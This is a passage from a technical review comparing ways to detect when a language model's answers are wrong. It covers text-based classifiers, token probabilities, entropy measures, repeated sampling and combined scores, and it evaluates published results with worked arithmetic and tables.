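That may be true, but F1 scores aren't enough to show it. If right labels are the positive class, F1 tends to be higher for a model that is right more often. In Vanacore and Kizilcec's study, Claude had the lowest average precision of the four models, at 0.44, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.50. Comparing the models by AUROC would have been fairer.

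### Using a larger model to read the explanation

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives a reason to try TF-IDF before a neural network that takes word order into account. On 1,008 items from six general classification tasks, TF-IDF with logistic regression classified 89.9% correctly, compared with 84.2% for a fine-tuned neural model, and it cost far less to run. The result may not hold for detecting mistakes, but testing both methods takes little effort.

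The next step up is a second language model that reads the whole trace. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, had GPT-4o-mini read traces from DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model, on 270 questions of fact and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini first listed every answer that the trace considered. A program turned the list into a multiple-choice question, and GPT-4o-mini predicted with a single letter which answer DeepSeek would give. The probabilities *p* of the letters then gave an uncertainty score, the entropy

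*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

If the reader gives Cambridge 90% and London 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At 50% each, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. With only 270 questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.05. Podolak and Verma conclude that the trace contains nearly all the information behind the stated confidence. But the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so although they are about equally good at finding mistakes, they don't always find the same ones.

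Two features of the prompts probably helped the reader. The researchers told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so its traces probably expressed more doubt than usual. In the first step, they also told GPT-4o-mini to add "the correct answer" to the list of candidates. Information from outside the trace could therefore have influenced the score, whether the researchers supplied that answer or GPT-4o-mini had to work it out.

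The reader's main advantage over a trained classifier is that it needs no labelled answers to produce a score. But it has to process each long trace twice, and it predicts which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is right, so a trace that points clearly to a wrong answer gets a low entropy. The method is also of little use for one-sentence rationales, which rarely mention more than one candidate answer. Podolak and Verma did not test a TF-IDF classifier on the same traces, so it is unclear whether the extra computation improves detection.

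### A recipe for a new task

#### How many labels

Few projects will have 24,190 labels to train on. About 1,000 labeled answers is a reasonable start if roughly 20% of them are wrong, since that gives about 200 mistakes. A team could train on 600 answers and test on the other 400. With about 80 mistakes in the test set, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06.

The team can check whether more labels would help by training on 150, 300 and then all 600 labelled answers. If the score on held-out answers is still rising at 600, the team can label more. The labelled answers should be a random sample of everything the model produces, because a sample of suspicious answers would teach the classifier little about mistakes that look fine.

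A set of 100 or 200 labels is too small to train a classifier on a full vocabulary. A program that tested 3,227 words at the usual 5% level would find about 160 that seemed to predict mistakes by chance alone. A logistic regression on two or three numbers, such as length and a hedge score, is safer. For instance, Ye and Durrett's small calibrator, trained on 64 to 128 labelled examples, benefited from its overlap score.

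#### Which split

Explanations that share a source should all go in the training set or all go in the test set, even if they come from different models or repeated attempts. The source is a transcript in the classroom study, but in other studies it may be a document, a patient or a question. The program should also build its vocabulary and word weights from the training texts only.

#### Which baselines

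| Baseline | What it uses | If the full classifier does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for every answer | Nothing | The classifier has no value |
| Label only | The model's answer | The explanation adds nothing to the label |
| Simple counts | Length and hedges | A learned vocabulary isn't worth the labelling effort |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | The words of the explanation | A more complex classifier isn't worth using |

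The full classifier should receive both the label and the explanation, so that its gain over the label-only baseline measures what the explanation adds. Open-ended answers have no fixed labels, so the topic or type of question can replace the label. A classifier that reads only the question is a stricter baseline.

The classifier can also get worse after the team starts using it, because TF-IDF ignores any word that did not occur in the training texts. If a new version of the model writes "echoes" where the old one wrote "repeats", the classifier loses that evidence without warning. The team can easily detect this by tracking the share of unknown words in each batch.

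## Comparing text signals with token probabilities and repeated sampling

The detectors described so far use only the model's written text and, in some cases, its stated confidence. Other methods ignore the wording. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and others ask the same question several times and compare the answers. These methods require more computation or more access to the model, so a team should know how much better they are before adopting them.

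### How the alternatives work

#### Sequence probability

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The sequence probability of a text with *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

A low product of token probabilities, *P*, suggests that the model could easily have written something else. But each extra token multiplies the product by another number below 1, so long texts almost always score low. Five tokens with a probability of 0.90 each give 0.59, while fifty tokens with 0.98 each give 0.36. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the *n*th root, *P*^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of tokens. The two texts then score 0.90 and 0.98, so the longer one ranks higher. Researchers often report the reciprocal of this root, called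 perplexity.

The arithmetic costs almost nothing, but the provider has to return the token probabilities.

#### Token entropy

Sequence probability uses only the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At position *t* it is

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) log₂ *p*ₜ(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. A detector usually averages it over all positions in the answer or the trace.

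Suppose the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits, although the chosen token's probability is still 0.5. Calculating entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a team that receives probabilities for only the few most likely tokens can only approximate it.

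#### The probability of "my answer is true"

A program can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, ask for a "yes" or "no" and compute

*P*(yes) / [*P*(yes) + *P*(no)]

from the probabilities of those two words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Other researchers use the word "True" and call the method P(True). It differs from stated confidence because the number comes from token probabilities and not from a percentage that the model writes. It costs one short extra request.

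#### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

For self-consistency, a program asks the same question *k* times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and computes

self-consistency = (samples that give the most common answer) / *k*.

Measuring agreement between repeated samples needs only the final answers, so it works with any model. It is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but free-form answers can express the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy therefore groups the samples by meaning, then computes the entropy of the groups. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts two answers in the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other.

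Suppose ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 over three meanings. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 bits.

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed. If the program skipped the grouping and all ten samples were worded differently, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the model would look far less certain than it was. Self-consistency in the example is 0.7 and would stay the same if the samples split 7, 1, 1 and 1, but semantic entropy would rise to 1.36 bits. Some versions of semantic entropy weight each sample by its sequence probability, so they also need token probabilities.

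Generating the samples is the main expense of repeated sampling. With traces of 3,000 tokens, ten samples for each of 1,000 questions take 30 million tokens, compared with 3 million for one answer each. The samples can run in parallel, so the wait need not be ten times as long, but generating them still costs ten times as much. Grouping the answers by meaning adds calls to the second model.

### Direct comparisons

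Devic and colleagues make the most direct comparison between text signals and token probabilities. For OpenThinker2-32B, sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.744 over ten datasets. This was only slightly higher than the averages for forking tokens (0.738), length (0.728) and the best single word (0.724), which the researchers had picked using the labels.

Sequence probability beat length on all ten datasets, but by more than three points only on TriviaQA. The two signals may perform similarly partly because longer traces have lower probabilities, which would be the case if sequence probability is the product of token probabilities over the whole trace, without length normalisation. A team that can see only the text of such a model's traces loses very little by using length instead.

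Braun and colleagues compared more signals on newer models. The table gives averages over Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks. The last column compares only responses of similar length.

| Signal | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.669 | 0.653 |
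| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |

In an ordinary batch, sampling ten responses per question was no better at finding mistakes than counting the tokens of one response. Pandey and colleagues, using other models, also found a text-based score at least as good as semantic entropy. But the entropies lose less than two points when only responses of similar length are compared, so they evidently contain information that length doesn't. That matters most on tasks where all the responses are about equally long. Even then, semantic entropy was only 0.001 better than mean token entropy, which needs only one response.

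Braun and colleagues' method, which also uses the model's internal activations, had the highest AUROC, at 0.711. None of these methods separates right from wrong answers very well on these benchmarks.

### How reasoning distorts the probability of the answer

A reasoning model usually settles on an answer in its trace before it writes the final reply. By then the answer is easy to predict from the preceding text, so its tokens get high probabilities whether it is right or wrong. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, a model reads a length in an image as 3 inches instead of 2. It makes the same mistake with and without reasoning, but gives the wrong answer a higher probability after reasoning.

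The tested models process both images and text. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. Each signal's score is a prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the error rate falls as a team rejects the answers the signal rates as riskiest. A ratio of 0 means the signal does no better than random rejection, and 1 means it ranks the answers perfectly.

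| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Sequence probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Mean token entropy of the answer | 0.41 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Probability of "yes, correct" | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

As the model became more accurate, the probability of its answer went from a fairly good warning of mistakes to none, while self-consistency became a better warning. Welch and colleagues describe self-consistency as robust under reasoning, which is true on three of their four datasets. On the fourth, which asks for a pet's breed, prompting the model to reason lowered self-consistency's ratio from 0.53 to 0.26 and also lowered the model's accuracy.

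A further experiment supports their explanation. The researchers took 3,900 answers to general-knowledge questions about images and replaced every mention of the answer in the trace with a placeholder. They then recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Replacing the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the mentions of the answer caused much of the distortion. The result on MathVista was harder to interpret because replacing random tokens also damaged the ranking, perhaps by breaking up the calculations.

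Althoubi reports something similar for text-only models. He trained a linear model on six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was −0.18 with reasoning on and +0.13 with reasoning off. For Qwen3-32B, it was negative in both modes. He concludes that a more probable answer predicts a mistake when reasoning is on. The weights don't quite establish that, because each one describes a signal's effect after accounting for the other five, and a signal with a negative weight can still be mildly positive on its own.

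One way around the problem is to measure probabilities over the trace instead of the final answer. Braun and colleagues' comparison did this using mean token entropy, which remained useful in models trained to reason.

#### Following uncertainty along the trace

Averaging over the trace discards the information about when the model was uncertain. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) kept some of that information in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. At each token, they computed several measures of uncertainty about the next token and about the eventual answer, including token entropy. They summarised each measure by its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well the line fitted. They then trained a logistic regression on these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

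On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five small models. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The results were much less stable on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Qwen2.5 scored highest on GSM8K, at 0.807, but only 0.519 on ProntoQA.

The profile can also flag likely mistakes early, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K from only the first 300 tokens. A program could therefore abandon a bad attempt partway through, whereas a length detector cannot flag one until the trace is already long. GSM8K problems are fairly short, though, so 300 tokens may be most of the trace for some of these models.

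The full method needs labelled answers. It also needs the model's weights, because one of its measures requires a gradient over all the model's parameters at every token. The simpler measures use only token probabilities and individually reached AUROCs of up to 0.78, so the gradient is probably not worth computing.

### Mistakes that recur in every sample

Repeated sampling works if a model that doesn't know the answer gives different answers each time, but models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues call a mistake self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested four models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, and compared right answers with each kind of mistake separately. The table gives averages over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

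| Signal | AUROC, mistakes that vary | AUROC, self-consistent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy misses repeated mistakes almost by definition. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so no right answer can look safer. The other two signals don't fail by definition, so their results are more informative. A model that repeats a mistake also tends to give it a high probability and to say it is correct when asked.

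How much this matters depends on how common self-consistent mistakes are. In two families of models, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent mistakes were therefore a larger share of the total in larger models. The models date from 2024 and had no reasoning training, so the trend may not hold for current models.

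A second model can help detect self-consistent mistakes, because different models often don't share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect self-consistent mistakes from both models' internal activations as they processed the answer. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. A team without access to activations could ask a second model the same question and flag disagreements, though Tan and colleagues did not test this.

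#### Reasoning makes mistakes more alike

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes mistakes more likely to recur. Qwen3 can answer with its reasoning switched on or off, so he could compare the two modes in the same model. For each problem with at least two wrong samples, he computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples give the same answer:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the number of wrong samples and *n*ₐ the number that give wrong answer *a*. If four of five wrong samples agree, *C* is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. If all five differ, it is 0.

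Reasoning raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.13. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Because models get fewer problems wrong when reasoning, and the remaining problems might be ones that tend to produce a particular wrong answer, Althoubi also compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The increase appeared in all nine of these comparisons that had enough data.

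The effect on triage was smaller than this suggests. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning also cut the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The next table shows how well agreement among eight samples separated right from wrong answers.

| Model and benchmarks | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
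| Qwen3-8B, four other benchmarks | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B, four other benchmarks | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Agreement worked slightly less well with reasoning on, although it worked better on two of the five individual benchmarks. An AUROC above 0.9 on MATH-500 is still excellent, so the phrase "Self-Consistency Never Notices" in the title of Althoubi's paper is too strong.

Length lost more when the benchmark changed. Its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 between MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks in all eight model setups that Althoubi tested. Agreement's AUROC fell in seven of them, while sequence log-probability became more informative in six. Two of the new benchmarks were multiple-choice, where response lengths vary less, so length's drop reflects the new format as well as the new questions.

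#### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions limit every signal in this comparison, including text signals, because a model sometimes guesses right. Suppose it knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its accuracy is *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. At best, a detector ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but it can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Counting those pairs as ties, the highest possible AUROC is

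*K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*/*a*.

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. That implies *K* = 0.18, so more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses and no detector could exceed an AUROC of about 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor against that limit. The limit is only approximate, because real models can often rule out one or two options, but it is still a reason not to compare an AUROC from a hard multiple-choice test with one from open-ended questions.

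### Access to token probabilities

Token probabilities are often unavailable for the models a team most wants to use. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for them unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them, but only when answering without reasoning.

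Access to token probabilities can also be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that several GPT-5 models returned the probability of each chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. With only the chosen tokens' probabilities, a user could still calculate sequence probability but not token entropy.

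Other companies set their own rules, which can change with a new model. Before building a detector on token probabilities, a team should send a test request with reasoning switched on and check that the response includes probabilities for the text it wants to score. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute every token's probability, including those in the trace.

When token probabilities are unavailable, a model's stated confidence is the obvious substitute, and reasoning training seems to have made it a better guide to correctness on some tasks. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared three related models with 32 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 for the ordinary model, 0.81 for one trained to imitate reasoning traces, and 0.93 after further training by reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, a test of factual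 recall, the AUROC stayed between 0.61 and 0.62. The ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 questions on two factual tests, while the reasoning models declined 76 and 63, which leaves more answers for someone to check.

### Choosing and combining signals

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Works best | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, hedges | Trace text; a token count is enough for length | Almost none | Long traces, questions of mixed difficulty | Confident errors; changes of task or format |
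| Stated confidence | The reply | A few tokens | Mathematics and other reasoning tasks | Wrongly recalled facts |
| Sequence probability | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | Almost none | Answers written without reasoning | High for any answer that the trace has already reached |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives too | Almost none | Averaged over the trace | As above, if measured only on the answer |
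| P(True) | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | One short request | Varies by model | Model endorses its own mistake |
| Uncertainty profile | Token probabilities for the trace, labelled answers | Training a small classifier | Stopping bad attempts early | Near chance on some tasks |
| Self-consistency | Final answers | *k* full responses | Reasoning models, short answers | Same mistake in every sample |
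| Semantic entropy | Final answers and a model to compare them | *k* full responses plus comparisons | Free-form answers | Same mistake in every sample |

Because the signals fail in different ways, combining them can work better than improving any one of them. Adding length to stated confidence already helped in the experiments by Devic and colleagues, at no extra cost. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined stated confidence with self-consistency in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Their score is the plain average of the two:

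score = ½ × self-consistency + ½ × average stated confidence,

where the second average covers only the samples that gave the most common answer. If two samples agree and state 90% and 80%, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If they disagree, the program picks one of the answers at random. With a stated confidence of 95%, that answer scores ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.725.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities and other subjects |
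|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two samples, combining stated confidence and self-consistency worked better on average than either signal alone with eight samples, in all three groups of subjects. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so self-consistency alone leaves many answers tied, and stated confidence can rank them. Adding the second signal helped much more than increasing the number of samples from two to eight.

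The 12.9-point gain in mathematics over a single stated confidence is somewhat inflated. It averages three tasks equally, and one of them is a set of only 60 competition problems on which stated confidence did unusually badly. The average gain on the other two tasks was about 8 points. In law, contrary to the general pattern, self-consistency with eight samples did slightly better than the two-sample combination.

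More elaborate combinations may not transfer to new tasks. Althoubi trained his six-signal model on MATH-500 and tested it on four other benchmarks, where its AUROC was on average 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. Del and colleagues' score has no weights to learn, so it cannot overfit to one benchmark. A team with few labelled answers should therefore start with an equal-weight average of two signals, and add a third only if it improves the ranking on questions from a different source.

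## Testing whether a detector will hold up on new data

A good AUROC on one set of answers is weak evidence that a detector will work on another. The detector may be recognising hard questions, reacting to the final answer or relying on patterns specific to one model. Checking for these in that order makes sense because the first two checks need no new data.

### Does the explanation add anything to the question?

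A classifier given only the question can sometimes predict whether the model will answer incorrectly, so the explanation is worth using only if adding it makes the prediction more accurate.

Moran and Whiting (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a study of whether models know what they can do. Their question-only classifier used 19 simple features, such as the question's length, its reading level and whether it contained mathematical notation. They then added 21 features of a text the model had written, including counts of hedges, self-corrections, digits and negations.

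They did this for the model's attempt at the question and for the reasoning it wrote beforehand, when asked whether it would be able to answer. That earlier reasoning explains a judgement of confidence rather than an answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right. "Own judgement" is how often the model said yes when asked 20 times whether it could answer.

| Benchmark and model | Own judgement | Question only | Question and confidence reasoning | Question and answer attempt |
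|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

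The answer attempt predicted mistakes better than the question alone in every row, but the gain varied widely. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, nearly all the signal came from the attempt. On MMLU-Pro, the attempt added only 0.022, which could be chance with 1,000 questions. Someone who saw only the 0.657 might credit the explanation with a result that came mostly from the question.

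The classifier that read the confidence reasoning beat the question-only classifier by between 0.07 and 0.13. This gain is a fairer measure of what the text adds than the comparison Moran and Whiting emphasise, which is with the model's own judgement. The classifier that read the reasoning beat that judgement on LegalBench, MathBench and MMLU-Pro, and they conclude that the text contains information the model's yes or no leaves out. But the question-only classifier also beat the model's judgement on all three benchmarks, though only narrowly on two.

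The effect of length also depended on the task. The paper describes length effects that "flip sign across domains", but it reports a negative effect on mathematics and almost none on retrieval (questions that depend on finding or recalling facts), so the signal is lost rather than reversed. A length rule tuned on mathematics might therefore do nothing on factual questions, though it shouldn't do much harm either.

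Whole classifiers transferred just as poorly. Moran and Whiting trained a classifier on the confidence reasoning from each of five benchmarks and tested it on the other four. On their own benchmarks, the classifiers had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.77. Of the 20 transfers, only three were clearly better than guessing. Two were between the mathematics sets (0.64 and 0.68), and one was from SQuAD to LegalBench (0.67). The reverse transfer, from LegalBench to SQuAD, had an AUROC of 0.51.

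A stricter version of the test compares two models' answers to the same question. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) applies it to models that locate objects in images, using 1,224 cases in which one model was right and another was wrong on the same item. It checks whether a detector rates the wrong answer as riskier than the right one, with each answer scored relative to the same model's other answers. A detector that only recognises hard items would do no better than chance. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations ranked second of twelve detectors on ordinary AUROC but eighth on this test, while another detector rose from ninth to third. A team can run the same comparison on text signals if two models have answered the same questions.

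A detector that only recognises hard questions doesn't need the explanation and can flag a question before the model runs.

### Does the detector read the reasoning or the final answer?

On SciCode, the answer attempt includes the program the model was asked to write, so the classifier may have relied more on the answer than on any reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two edits that help show which of these a classifier relies on.

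Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left after someone with three boxes of 12 gives away 5 pencils. The right answer is 31, but a model writes "3 × 12 = 38", then "38 − 5 = 33", and ends with "Final Answer: 33". The FORCE edit replaces the last line with the correct answer in a standard wording, and the REMOVE edit deletes the line. Both leave the faulty multiplication in place, and the researchers still count the response as wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should therefore work about as well as it did before the edits.

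The researchers applied both edits to eight detectors, using five models and four benchmarks. One detector measures how often ten samples give the same answer. Its AUROC under FORCE was exactly 0.50 for every model and benchmark, because all ten samples now agreed.

The results for RACE are more surprising, because its designers meant it to assess reasoning. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, built it from four scores:

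- how far other samples contradict the steps of the main trace
- how much the sampled answers vary
- how well the main reasoning predicts those answers
- what share of the people, places and other entities in the trace disappears when a second model condenses it to the essential steps

RACE had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91 on unaltered outputs from seven reasoning models on four question-answering datasets. Zollicoffer and colleagues used other models and benchmarks, and their edits caused large changes.

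| Benchmark | Model | RACE under FORCE | RACE under REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Tracking (following objects as people swap them) | Gemma-3-27B | 0.762 | 0.547 |
| BBH-Tracking | Nemotron-30B | 0.276 | 0.762 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-3-27B | 0.243 | 0.590 |
| MATH-500 | Nova Pro | 0.734 | 0.722 |

The first row shows that RACE's score depends heavily on how the response ends. It does not measure a drop from RACE's normal performance, because both columns describe edited text. In the third row, under FORCE, RACE rated the right answer as riskier in about three-quarters of pairs.

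FORCE can itself reveal which responses were originally wrong. After the edit, the pencil calculation still leads to 33, but the stated answer is 31. A response that was originally right has no such mismatch. RACE checks whether the reasoning predicts the answers, so it could detect the mismatch, which may be why it did well in the first row. The mismatch can't explain the very low scores in the next two rows. REMOVE avoids this mismatch, but the wrong answer often remains in the last line of working, as "38 − 5 = 33" does here.

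A detector can also work well by relying on the final answer. Self-consistency uses only final answers and is one of the better ways to find mistakes. The edits matter most when a team is paying to process long traces, because the team can skip the trace if a detector does no better with it than with the answer alone.

#### TRACT

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built their own detector, TRACT, which scores how a set of traces develops. It has eleven features in three groups.

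| Group | What it covers | Signs of a likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Individual steps | Many questions, wordy steps, steps no longer than the one before |
| Structure | The course of the trace | Hedges becoming more frequent, step lengths becoming more erratic, one sample with far more steps, few colons, no long step |
| Content | Words in the traces | Samples using different words halfway through and at the end, the same name in consecutive steps |

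To measure how different two samples are, the program divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, then subtracts the result from 1. "The total is 31" and "The total is 33" share three of five distinct words, so their difference is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

The researchers fixed the size and direction of the weights in advance, so TRACT needs no labelled answers. It also reduces the influence of the coherence and content groups when a model writes in flowing prose, where a rhetorical question may be only a matter of style. It multiplies those two groups by

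1 − exp(−(*w* − 28)²/100),

where *w* is the average number of words per step. The multiplier is 0 at 28 words per step and 0.63 at 18.

On unaltered traces, TRACT's average AUROC over the four benchmarks ranged from 0.59 for Nova Pro to 0.78 for Nemotron-30B. The gap was widest on BBH-Tracking, where AUROC was 0.84 for Nemotron-30B, 0.54 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.45 for Nova Pro. Nova Pro's 0.45 is below chance, so reviewers would have done slightly better checking the answers TRACT rated safest than those it rated riskiest. The other 19 combinations of model and benchmark did not fall below 0.5, but a team using Nova Pro would have had no warning of this failure from the method.

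TRACT often scored exactly the same under FORCE and REMOVE. The design nearly guarantees this result, which the researchers present as robustness, because the program discards the lines that announce an answer before it computes any features. In some cases, though, the edits changed TRACT's score. For GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.81 on the original traces to about 0.70 after either edit, so some of its signal there came from the way the responses ended.

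TRACT also needs ten samples per question, so it takes about as much compute as semantic entropy. Eight of the eleven features could be computed from a single trace, but the content group, which was especially informative on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, relies mainly on comparing samples. A team that has already generated ten samples should also compare their final answers, since this takes almost no extra compute. For Nova Pro on BBH-Tracking, a classifier that combined TRACT with exact agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.72.

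### Does it survive a change of model and format?

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), from the same team as SELFDOUBT, tests SELFDOUBT's hedge ratio on a very different model. It audits the language model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices, which has about 3 billion parameters. Apps often show this model's output directly to users with no further checks.

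The first experiment covered 3,019 short answers for which the model had stated at least 80% confidence. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. The researchers measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and trained classifiers to predict which answers were right. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible method had one of 0.566. Stated confidence was the strongest single feature, but its effect size corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.526.

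Logistic regression did better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.525 to 0.571 for the AUROC, although Pandey and colleagues call the result statistically indistinguishable from chance. Their equivalence test shows only that the AUROC is below 0.60, the minimum they had chosen for a useful filter. Gemma-3-4B had a slightly lower AUROC than the Apple model, at 0.542, although they describe the Apple model's mistakes as harder to spot than those of any comparable model.

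Selecting only confident answers makes the test harder, because it removes the mistakes that low stated confidence would have revealed. An AUROC of 0.55 on such answers therefore isn't directly comparable with results from an unselected batch. The selection probably made little difference for this model, though, because its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, whether it was right or wrong.

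The second experiment let the model write freely and compared several signals on trivia questions and school mathematics problems.

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedge ratio | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Hedge ratio plus stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The hedge ratio had averaged 0.767 on full traces in Pandey and colleagues' original study, where it clearly beat length. In this test, it added nothing to length on either task. After the researchers removed the part of the ratio that length could predict, its AUROC was 0.449 on TriviaQA and 0.502 on GSM8K. The model, the questions and the amount of reasoning all differed from the original study, so it is unclear which caused the failure. Length still helped on the mathematics problems, where the model had some working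 to write out.

#### Repeated sampling as a remedy

Since agreement among samples still worked, Pandey and colleagues used it as a filter that withholds an answer when five samples disagree too much. They chose the cut-off using a separate set of questions. On 103 factual questions, accuracy was 42.7% across all answers and 82.8% across the accepted ones.

The cost was high. The filter accepted only 28.2% of the answers, and the published percentages imply the following counts.

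| | Withheld | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 54 | 5 | 59 |
| Right answers | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Total | 74 | 29 | 103 |

The filter caught 92% of the mistakes but also withheld 45% of the right answers, and generating the samples took five times the computation.

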